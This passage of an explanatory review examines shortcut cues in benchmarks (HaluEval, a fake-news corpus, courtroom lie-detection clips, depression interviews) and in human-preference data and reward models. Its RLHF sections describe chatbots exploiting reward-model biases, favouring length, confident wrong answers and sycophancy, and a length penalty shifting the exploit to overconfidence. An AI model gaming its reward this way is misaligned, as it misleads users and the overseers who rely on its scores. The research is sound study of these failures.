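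There is better evidence that recent models use the answer options in some way. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 language models on 15 benchmarks with and without the options. Models trained to reason at length were especially good at using the options, and sometimes scored much higher with them. They may have worked backwards from the options or eliminated unlikely ones, which takes more skill than counting negations but still differs from producing an answer without them.

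Chandak and colleagues recommend that models answer in their own words and that a second model compare each response with a reference answer. On the questions they studied, the second model agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. This method also changed the ranking of several models and showed more room for improvement on benchmarks that had looked nearly saturated in multiple-choice form.

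### Hallucination benchmarks and nearly clean datasets

Namjoo and colleagues applied the same six features to 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Texts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | 20,000 | 94.4% | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | 20,000 | 74.2% | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | 1,580 | 68.9% | 0.715 |
| SNLI | 6,607 | 55.8% | 0.591 |
| OpenBookQA | 2,000 | 75.0% | 0.542 |
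| BoolQ | 3,270 | 61.8% | 0.525 |
| PIQA | 3,676 | 50.2% | 0.509 |
| RTE | 277 | 48.7% | 0.500 |

HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Its question-answering part pairs 10,000 correct answers with 10,000 hallucinated ones. The correct answers average 2.3 words and the hallucinated ones 11.2, so a program can separate them almost perfectly by length. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the length features and two related measures, word length and repetition, AUC fell to 0.544. Janiak and colleagues had already reported the length difference in 2025.

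A detector that learned this rule would be useless in practice, since it would flag a correct answer for being a full sentence. The flaw also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval with their original labels. The six features recover those labels with an AUC of 0.971. The problem is less extreme in MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical research with hallucinated alternatives. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710, and adding the other features raises it.

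Accuracy can be misleading in these comparisons. A program that calls every OpenBookQA option wrong scores 75%, because three of the four options for each question are wrong. OpenBookQA's 75% therefore doesn't show that it is worse than TruthfulQA, at 68.9%. OpenBookQA's AUC is only slightly above chance.

The six features were almost useless for predicting the labels in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. RTE, a small inference dataset, looks cleanest, but with only 277 texts its true AUC could plausibly be as high as 0.57. A low AUC rules out only these six cues. SNLI and OpenBookQA, for example, look fairly clean here, but Gururangan and colleagues found telltale wording in SNLI, and Geva and colleagues found annotators' personal habits in OpenBookQA.

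Even after the examples that are easy to guess are removed, a benchmark can contain shortcuts. GoldenSwag is a corrected subset of HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. Without special training, models that see only the options do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But when Chandak and colleagues trained their classifier on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

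### A fake-news corpus on which models reach 99%

In one of the most popular fake-news datasets, the label depends on who published the article, whereas the labels in the hallucination benchmarks at least refer to the answers themselves. The 21,417 "real" articles all come from the news agency Reuters, and the 23,481 "fake" ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Models routinely score 98% or 99% on this dataset. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) looked for the source of these scores, mainly using simple classifiers that count words and word pairs.

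The easiest cue is a field that gives each article's subject. Real articles have two subject values and fake ones have six others, so a classifier given only this field made no mistakes. Most studies use the text instead, but it also contains giveaways. The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. Unless researchers remove duplicates first, 19.4% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

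Removing all three problems lowered the F1 of a logistic regression only from 0.994 to 0.981. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words that the classifier relied on most and retrained it, and it still reached 0.926. With those words restored, it reached 0.933 with only 543 training articles. "Said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of agency reports, were among the strongest signs of a real article, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to a fake one. The classifier had learned the house styles of two kinds of publisher, and deleting a short list of words would not remove those styles.

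Verma next trained classifiers on articles about some subjects and tested them on others. The F1 of the best word-counting classifier dropped from 0.991 to 0.807. Much of the drop came from the test set, in which only 12% of articles were fake, compared with 46% before. When fake articles are rare, even a few false alarms make up a large share of the articles a classifier flags. F1 was 0.943 when the original proportions were restored, so the classifier did perform worse on new subjects, but by much less than the score of 0.807 suggests.

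A stronger model, the small pretrained language model DistilBERT, did worse. It scored 0.999 on the ordinary test but only 0.689 on the new subjects, even with the proportions restored. Five training runs gave similar results. It also scored above 0.999 on held-out articles about the training subjects, so a developer without articles on the new subjects would have had no warning of the drop. Splitting the articles by date barely lowered either model's score, probably because publishers' styles changed little over the period.

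Verma also tested the models on LIAR, a collection of short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. On its 1,267 test statements, the models' AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57. None of the three models matched the 56% accuracy of calling every statement real.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. The LIAR statements average 18 words and the news articles about 415, so the models faced a different kind of text as well as new sources. A one-sentence claim is also hard to judge without looking anything up, whatever a model learned in training. The subject-only classifier and the tests on new subjects are clearer evidence that the 99% score measures something other than truth. Verma limits the conclusion to this dataset and others built from separate sets of publishers.

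### Courtroom videos and lie detection

Labels for lies are even harder to get. People correctly judge whether a speaker is lying only about 54% of the time, according to research cited by Lin, Ma and colleagues (2025) in *SVC 2025*, so a majority vote of annotators would be a poor gold label. The Real-life Trial dataset instead bases its labels on guilty verdicts, acquittals and exonerations. It has 121 clips, averaging 28 seconds, of 56 defendants and witnesses, with 61 clips labelled deceptive and 60 truthful.

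Some of these labels are probably wrong, since courts make mistakes and a guilty defendant can tell the truth throughout a 28-second clip. It is hard to find out how many are wrong, because new annotators can't tell who is lying either.

The first system tested on the clips was 60% to 75% accurate, and human observers reached 62%, according to *Automated Deception Detection from Videos* (2023). Later systems reportedly reached up to 99%. *Can lies be faked?* (2022) found that all the published classifiers it compared beat the human score, but it warns that the dataset is too small to show that they would work in the real world.

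Mambreyan and Punskaya (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, found that the speaker's sex is a simple cue to whether a clip is labelled deceptive. In a summary of the project, *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection* (2021), Mambreyan reports that 64.5% of the 76 clips of women are labelled deceptive, compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men. This difference results from which trials the dataset's makers chose and is not evidence that women lie more. A program that labelled every woman deceptive and every man truthful would be right on 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%, which is better than the human observers did.

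To test how well a real classifier could do this way, Mambreyan and Punskaya trained one to predict the speaker's sex, without showing it which clips were lies. They then counted every clip it labelled as a woman speaking as a lie. Using features that track movement in the video, this method was 64.6% accurate, while a classifier trained on the truth-or-lie labels was 57.4% accurate. The sex-based classifier had the lower AUC, however, at 59.3% compared with 69.3%.

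Hand-annotated facial expressions gave a different result. Across seven learning methods, classifiers trained on the labels scored 72% to 78%, and those trained on sex scored 60% to 65%. Sex therefore explains much of the performance but leaves a gap of 9 to 16 points. Some of the gap could be real skill at spotting lies, or it could come from another artefact, such as recognising a speaker who appears in several clips. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because with 121 clips each score has a standard error of about four points.

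Mambreyan and Punskaya also tried leading techniques on a dataset without the bias, where the techniques did no better than chance. Mambreyan concludes that there is no evidence that AI lie detection works. That goes a little far, because lies may be less visible in that dataset, but the courtroom results can't show that AI lie detection works either.

Later competitions have tested whether detectors work on recordings from new sources. In 2025, 21 teams trained systems on the courtroom clips and two laboratory datasets, and the best system was 62.4% accurate. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the following year's results. The second-placed system had an accuracy of 57.6% and an F1 of only 7.7%, so it almost never correctly identified the class that F1 measures. A program that always chose the other class would therefore have been at least 56% accurate.

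The winning system did much better, with an accuracy of 71.4% and an F1 of 63.9%. It turned measurements of facial movement and emotion into written descriptions and had a language model analyse them. This is the most encouraging result of the group, but it comes from one system in one competition, and nobody appears to have checked whether the system relied on cues such as sex.

### Interviews in which the interviewer gives away the answer

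Models for detecting depression often train on DAIC-WOZ, a set of interviews with an animated character called Ellie. A person in another room controls her, choosing from 191 fixed prompts. The labels come from participants' ratings of their own symptoms on a questionnaire, so they are also indirect. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in their paper *DAIC-WOZ*, noticed that models tended to score higher when they received Ellie's words as well as the participant's. Other researchers had explained this by saying that her words gave the models useful context.

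Burdisso and colleagues tested the explanation with a partial-input baseline. They trained two kinds of model on 107 interviews, once with only the participant's words and once with only Ellie's, and evaluated them on another 35. The scores are F1, averaged over the depressed and non-depressed groups:

| Model | Participant only | Ellie only | Must both say "depressed"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
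| Word-based network | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

A model given none of the participant's words could therefore do at least as well as one given all of them. Burdisso and colleagues deliberately exploited the flaw to reach 0.90, the highest score reported at the time on these interviews using text alone.

Nearly all the information was in the second half of the interview. The transformer scored an F1 of 0.60 with Ellie's first-half prompts and 0.84 with her second-half prompts, the same as with the full set. In the second half, Ellie asks about past mental health problems. If a participant has had a diagnosis, she follows up with questions such as "do you still go to therapy now?" The model can learn to detect these follow-up questions, which reveal the participant's answer.

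This information is relevant to depression, whereas the length of an answer is irrelevant to whether it is true. People with a past diagnosis may well be more likely to be depressed now, and a doctor would want to know about it. But a developer who wants to detect depression from how people speak would get a model that detects whether an interviewer has already found a reason to ask more. The model would probably fail with an interviewer who followed a different script.

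The evaluation set has only 35 participants, 12 of them depressed, which limits what the comparison shows. The word-based network's scores of 0.85 and 0.88 correspond to five errors and four, and the transformer's scores correspond to nine and five. It is therefore uncertain whether Ellie's words are more informative than the participants'. It is much clearer that Ellie's words are informative at all, since calling nobody depressed would produce 12 errors.

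#### What a larger follow-up found

In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two more datasets. The clearest result came from ANDROIDS, a set of Italian interviews with 64 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression and 52 who were not depressed. A transformer scored 0.98 using only the interviewer's side and 0.79 using only the participant's. The word-based network scored 0.97 and 0.93. The high scores from the interviewer's side are surprising because the interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

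Transcription errors may be part of the explanation. ANDROIDS has no written transcripts, so Watawana and colleagues used speech-recognition software to transcribe the stretches in which the participant was not speaking. They did the same for the third dataset, where one interviewer line reads "Thanks for watching!", which presumably nobody said. If the software outputs words during silences, the "interviewer" text could also reveal how often and how long a participant paused. Those pauses might be a real sign of depression, but they would be unrelated to the interviewer's questions.

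Watawana and colleagues also scored their models on DAIC-WOZ's separate test set of 47 interviews, where the results differed. The transformer did better with the participant's words (0.68) than with Ellie's (0.53). The word-based network did slightly better with Ellie's words (0.62) than with the participant's (0.59), but both scores were far lower than before. On the third dataset, the transformer again did better with the interviewer's words (0.56) than with the participant's (0.40).

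The fall from 0.88 to 0.62 probably has a lot to do with luck in the earlier scores. The researchers had tried several configurations on the 35 evaluation interviews and kept the best, which probably inflated the scores whichever speaker's words the model received. A model that always gives the same answer scores below 0.5 on this measure, so the participant-only scores of 0.59 and 0.68 suggest some ability to recognise depression from what people say, but much less than the score of 0.85 did.

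### Noisy labels, biased construction and remaining skill

The main problem in TruthfulQA and HaluEval was how people or language models had written the true and false answers, rather than noisy labels. Experts could check most of the answers, and few people would dispute the true ones, so the noise ceiling is close to 100%.

The fake-news and courtroom labels, by contrast, stand in for something nobody checked directly, which lowers the score an honest judge could reach. If one in ten articles from the flagged outlets were accurate, a perfect fact-checker would score about 95% on the fake-news dataset, four points below Verma's best word-counting classifier. If the verdicts gave the wrong label for one courtroom clip in ten, a perfect lie detector would match about 90% of the labels. A score of 99% would then be evidence that the system had learned something other than how to detect lies,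 or that its makers had tuned it to those 121 clips.

The amount of skill that remains also varies. Verma found no sign that the fake-news models could judge truth, although they recognised publishers very well. The lie detectors that Mambreyan and Punskaya tested performed at chance once the bias was removed, and the 2026 competition does not settle whether a newer system can do better. The depression models kept a modest ability when given only the participant's words. Models ranked similarly on TruthfulQA after it was trimmed, which suggests that most of the differences between them were real, even though a program that counts negations can score well above chance.

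## Do higher scores on human-preference data show better judgment of answers?

Developers use people's choices between chatbot answers to rank chatbots and to train them. These choices are labels on which people disagree, much like votes on whether a comment is offensive. Training adds another risk, because a chatbot can learn to exploit any shortcut in the model that scores its answers.

### From a choice to a reward

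*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists things to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. The label is whichever answer an annotator picks.

A reward model learns from many such choices to give each answer a number, its reward. The usual training method is the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two rewards into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

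P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the reward model gives the short answer 2.0 and the long one 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the short answer is 69%. The training penalty is cross-entropy, which here is 0.37 if the annotator chose the short answer and 1.17 if they chose the long one. Training adjusts the model to lower the average penalty.

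If three of four annotators chose the short answer and the model learns from all four votes, the best prediction is 75%, which requires a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10, between the two answers. If it learns only from the majority vote, the penalty keeps shrinking as the difference grows, so training doesn't teach the model to treat a three-to-one vote as less certain than a unanimous one.

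Developers can then use the reward model in place of annotators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers and returns the one with the highest score.

### How often annotators agree

Two widely used preference datasets are MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 with three to five. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs on which every preference was slight. Agreement, measured with a kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

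Published agreement figures can be much higher because dataset makers filter the votes first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.49 for annotators who compared two answers directly on a scale from "much better" to "much worse". The team then kept the three most similar judgments per pair and dropped pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.88. Together, the two exclusions removed about three in ten pairs.

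Some of this increase is automatic. If five people each chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three most similar votes would produce perfect agreement. On a longer scale, the filtering still raises agreement, but by less. HelpSteer3, with more than 40,000 pairs, has a kappa of 0.89 after similar filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, credit careful recruitment and quality control as well as the filtering, but this kappa doesn't measure how often the annotators agreed before filtering.

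Filtering may remove careless votes, but it also removes differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of disputes by hand. The desired amount of detail contributed to 38% of the disputes in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, formatting to 20% and 32%, and errors in the answers to 14% and 24%. A dispute could have several causes.

### What accuracy a reward model can reach

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models on each dataset and tested them against every annotator's choice on 500 new pairs. The best models matched those choices 66% of the time on MultiPref and 68% on HelpSteer2. Two much larger published reward models scored 65% and 64% on MultiPref. The differences are small enough to be chance, so this is stagnation by the definition used earlier.

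It is less clear that the benchmark is saturated. If annotators were unanimous on 61% of MultiPref pairs and split three to one on the other 39%, a model that always chose the majority's answer would match about 90% of the votes (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.75). The real ceiling is probably well below this, because some disputed pairs split evenly, the 39% leaves out slight disagreements, and four votes per pair tend to understate how divided people are. A score of 66% could still be well short of that ceiling.

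Ties also complicate the comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of its MultiPref judgments were ties, which it ignored in both training and testing. The Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie, so a model trained this way never learns directly that two answers are equally good.

### Benchmarks with a clear answer

*RewardBench* (2024) avoids much of this difficulty by using pairs in which one answer is meant to be clearly better, such as correct code paired with buggy code. It has 2,985 pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 50 of the pairs that their best reward models most often got wrong. Three annotators judged each pair, and their majority vote matched the label on 98% of them. Wrong labels should be especially common among such pairs,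 so this is good evidence that the ceiling is high, although with only 50 pairs the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 90%.

The same reward models can score very differently on the two kinds of benchmark. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models on MultiPref and HelpSteer3. The models scored between 72% and 84% on RewardBench but between 56% and 63% on PPE-P, a benchmark of crowd preferences. Some of this gap probably comes from disagreements within the crowd, which no reward model could predict from the answers alone.

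A dataset can contain artefacts even when the right answer is clear. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the right answer often appears in a box and the wrong one after the heading "# Answer". GPT-4 also supplied some of the labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on RewardBench. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced PPE, had already found that among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results when developers used the reward models to train language models.

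*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built mostly from unpublished questions by real users. For most of its 1,865 questions, a reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Malik and colleagues avoided labels based on human preferences because those are subjective. The best model they tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on recognising answers that stay on topic but only 66.3% on checking precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter. The model still led in March 2026, according to *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026).

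RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model will perform in some uses better than in others. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from other benchmarks. The models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose. However, when the researchers used each of 17 reward models to train a chatbot, those scoring between 50% and 69% produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring ones did much worse because they had been built from a different language model than the chatbot. A higher score can therefore reflect better judgment without leading to a better chatbot.

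### How much of the gain is length?

Longer answers tend to win comparisons, and Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much this contributes to the gains in reward from RLHF. They trained chatbots on three datasets: WebGPT (general questions), Stack (technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with artificially generated preferences). They then compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, so that any remaining gain could not come from longer answers.

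They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded only closeness to a target length, set above the original average. A panel of simulated annotators, run on OpenAI's language models, compared each trained chatbot with the original:

| Dataset | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
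| WebGPT | 2% | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 53% | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 27% | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length rule did about as well as the reward models, which suggests the reward models added little beyond a preference for length. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates. On WebGPT, the chatbot trained on the length rule averaged 118 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original chatbot averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for straying too far from the original chatbot discouraged padding and led the trained chatbot to write more descriptive answers.

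These were small models from 2023, and later work shows that large gains are possible with almost no extra length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training doubled the average length of a chatbot's answers from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method designed to prevent this raised the chatbot's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark judged by a language model, from 77.2 to 92.8, while the average answer grew by seven tokens.

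Reward models are still biased by answer length, but some now favour shorter answers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) found a correlation of 0.53 between reward and length in a standard Bradley-Terry model, and its correction lowered this only to 0.47. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics by lengthening correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 without making them wrong. An older model could not distinguish the shorter correct answers from incorrect ones, but it usually scored the lengthened correct answers higher. Several newer models, trained on data chosen to remove the preference for length, penalised the longer answers and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

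### Adjusting chatbot rankings for style

Public rankings such as Chatbot Arena ask visitors to choose between the answers of two chatbots. Bradley-Terry can turn the choices into a rating for each chatbot, and a style-adjusted ranking adds a term for differences in style:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(q_A − q_B + b × d))

Here q is a chatbot's adjusted rating, d is the difference in length and b is the estimated effect of length on votes. Further terms can cover headings, lists and bold type. If chatbot A beats B in 60% of votes, the terms in the exponent total 0.41. If length accounts for 0.30 of this, the adjusted ratings differ by 0.11, and A's expected win rate when answers are of equal length is 53%.

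AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, makes a similar adjustment for length. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites a finding that the adjustment raised AlpacaEval's agreement with the Arena ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Longer answers can still get the higher adjusted score. In *GIFT* (2025), a new training method produced answers nearly twice as long as those from a standard method and had the higher length-adjusted win rate, 48.8% against 35.3%.

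### Is length part of what people want?

A preference for longer answers or headings is not necessarily a mistake, because a longer answer may contain more information and headings can make it easier to use. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this for length. The adjustment to rankings cannot show whether the preference is a mistake. If the better chatbots write longer answers because a full explanation takes more words, the length term may include part of their real advantage.

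The AlpacaEval result suggests that the model judge gave more weight to length than people did, since reducing the influence of length brought the ranking closer to human votes, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to length. Singhal and colleagues also trained a WebGPT reward model on data in which the preferred answer was no more likely to be the longer one. Its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. The original model had therefore learned to predict people's choices mostly from length, whether or not those choices were sensible. Another change to the training halved the correlation between reward and length but slightly improved accuracy, so such heavy reliance on length was unnecessary.

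Fein and colleagues' mathematics test examines more directly whether length is a shortcut, because a wrong answer should not beat a right one on length alone. For questions without a correct answer, researchers could adapt the earlier test on edited comments by lengthening answers without adding information. There may be no single right length, since Zhang and colleagues' annotators often disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

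### Confident tone, agreement and writing style

Reward models also respond to how certain an answer sounds. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without this hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. A direct answer is reasonable when the chatbot is likely to be right, but a reward model that also favours confident mistakes rewards the chatbot for sounding certain when it is wrong.

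The five models also showed sycophancy, a tendency to reward agreement with the user, and favoured or penalised answers that resembled the writing of particular language models. Fein and colleagues tried to correct the biases by finding a direction in a reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a feature, such as length, and removing it. This reduced the biases involving length, hedging and the order of answers without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2. Sycophancy and the sensitivity to writing style were harder to reduce. We can't rank the biases by their effect on chatbots, because these tests show how reward models react to a feature, whereas Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the gain from training came from a feature.

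### Why training makes a shortcut worse

On a leaderboard, a small preference for long answers costs a reward model a few wrong choices. In RLHF, the chatbot can change its answers to take advantage of that preference. The ideal result of the usual training method is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

The constant β sets the penalty for departing from the original chatbot. Suppose it is equally likely to give a long or a short answer, the long one receives 0.3 more reward, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the long answer by e³, or about 20, so the trained chatbot will give it 95% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same difference in reward means only 57% of people would prefer the long answer. Real training may stop before this point, but the calculation shows how a slight bias can come to dominate a chatbot's answers.

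Correcting one bias in a reward model may lead a chatbot to exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with and without a penalty for length. The penalty shortened its answers as intended, but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Neither harm appeared without the penalty, so the penalty caused them. The reward model still gave higher scores to confident answers, and once length was penalised, a confident tone became an easier way to earn reward.

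Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction to a reward model succeeded, shifted the bias elsewhere or went too far. A chatbot trained with the corrected model may write answers unlike any in that set. The researchers therefore recommend training a chatbot with the model, or using the model for best-of-N sampling, and then checking the answers for accuracy and other biases. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed had enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without causing another.

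### When a language model is the judge

Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper than asking people, but the model can be biased. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. If a chatbot's reward model and its judge share a bias, training will raise the chatbot's score even when people see no improvement.

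Model judges also tend to pick a winner where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested the instructions that Arena-Hard gives its judge. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner in 73.8% of pairs where people disagreed and 73.1% of pairs where they agreed on the better answer. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply with a sensitive request, the judge preferred the answer that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

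A model judge can penalise a reasonable policy on contested questions. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of the most divisive questions in WildBench, another benchmark with a model judge. In the 21 where the dispute was over whether to comply, the judge always scored the compliant response higher. In six others, a chatbot had asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost in five of them. A chatbot designed to be cautious could therefore score lower for behaving as its developer intended.

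### Modelling disagreement

Some researchers have tried to build reward models that predict when people will disagree. Zhang and colleagues built a model that predicts both the average reward for an answer and how much people's opinions of it vary. On MultiPref, its AUC for detecting strongly disputed pairs was 0.62, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which is slightly worse than guessing. Both models predicted people's choices with 66% accuracy, so the new model was better at detecting disputes and no less accurate, though it still missed many disputes.

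Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, instead predict how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. Their method learns from the data how large a difference in reward separates "slightly better" from "better", and about 85% of its predictions were within one step of the annotator's choice. This uses information that is lost when annotators' ratings are reduced to which answer they preferred, but it describes the strength of one person's preference, not how much people differ.

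Fang and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot determine the size of the average rewards or the spread of opinion, because doubling all of them leaves a model's predictions unchanged. They therefore add labels showing whether each answer exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. With these labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73% to between 78% and 82% for models trained on MultiPref. But other AI models supplied the labels, so some of the gain may come from those models' judgment of quality rather than from a better account of disagreement. On the crowd preferences in PPE-P, two of the three versions did worse than ordinary Bradley-Terry.

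A simpler change is to train on soft labels instead of the majority vote. In Fang and colleagues' comparison on MultiPref, the reward model trained on majority labels was more accurate on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but the one trained on soft labels was more accurate on crowd preferences (59.3% against 57.1%) and gave more realistic probabilities. The researchers also used each reward model to train a chatbot and measured the quality of its answers with a separate, stronger reward model. The answers soon began to get worse with the majority-label model. They kept their quality better with the soft-label model, even though it had scored lower on RewardBench.

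## Can better labels or filtered data restore the measurement?

To try to repair its benchmark, the research group could correct wrong labels, score models against all the votes instead of the gold label, write stricter instructions, or delete comments that give the answer away. It could also leave the data alone and train models to ignore known cues. Each remedy addresses a different fault, and some introduce others.

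### Correcting the labels

Correction works best where people can check the answer. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, covers 57 subjects from law to virology. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error. Of the 100 virology questions, 57 had errors. In 33 of these, the answer marked as correct was wrong, and most of the others were unclear or had several right answers.

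Without the flawed virology questions, the scores of ten leading models rose from 55–60% to 86–93%, and their order changed. Llama 3.1 405B went from eighth of the ten to joint first. But only 43 questions remained, so three questions separated the best model from the worst, and chance could easily account for the new order. GPT-4's score on human sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. The corrections can't explain this fall, because a model that misses 9% of all the questions can't miss more than half of the sound ones unless very few are sound. The two scores probably came from different test conditions. The results are therefore better evidence that the old virology scores were too low than that the old ranking was wrong.

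In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow et al. (2025) revised samples from 15 older benchmarks, many of them considered saturated. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that any model got wrong. On SVAMP, which contains simple arithmetic problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3, so faulty questions had caused 77% of the errors. The share was 48% on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics.

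These results also show how a plateau in scores can be mistaken for a noise ceiling. The best models scored about 95% on GSM8K. About half of the remaining errors were the models' own, although many researchers blamed bad labels. The inspection could still have missed faulty questions, because nobody checked questions on which every model gave the recorded answer.

Vendrow and colleagues repaired the benchmarks mostly by deleting questions. On the 14 benchmarks without images, they corrected 26 answers and removed 310 of the 3,062 questions. On the other benchmark, which asks about photographs, they removed 352 of 600. One of these asked whether a baby had socks on, which the photograph did not show. Deletion makes sense in a test of reliability, where every error should come from the model. But an offensiveness benchmark is meant to include contested comments. If the group kept only its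 350 unanimous comments, it would have a cleaner test of easy cases, and the swear-word classifier and the concept classifier would still both score 91%.

Removing items also requires deciding how serious a fault must be. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculates two leaderboards for AI agents, once after removing every flagged task and once after removing only those with major faults. Publishing both versions lets readers see how much the ranking depends on that decision.

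#### Contested labels

An annotator who mislabelled an item by accident would usually accept the correction. Genuine disagreement can't be corrected in this way. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a larger panel can establish that this is the more common view, but not that the other 40% are mistaken.

Automatic searches for wrong labels can mistake disagreement between annotators for error. Some treat a label as suspect if a model keeps giving it a low probability during training. In *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024) found that this probability fell as annotators disagreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.45 across three datasets of offensive or hateful posts. A search for improbable labels would therefore flag many contested posts as errors.

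Known wrong labels can still help show whether a model has been trained on a benchmark or tuned too closely to it. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels with a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels they detected 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. They suspect that the benchmark leaked into the model's training or that its developers tuned the model too closely to the benchmark. This check would be less reliable on contested labels, because a model could agree with a disputed label without having seen it.

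### Scoring against the spread of opinion

The group could ask models to predict disagreements instead of settling them. The Learning with Disagreements competitions of 2021, 2023 and 2025 tested systems this way. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third, which used datasets on irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and natural language inference. Systems predicted each item's soft label in one task and the label each annotator had chosen in the other.

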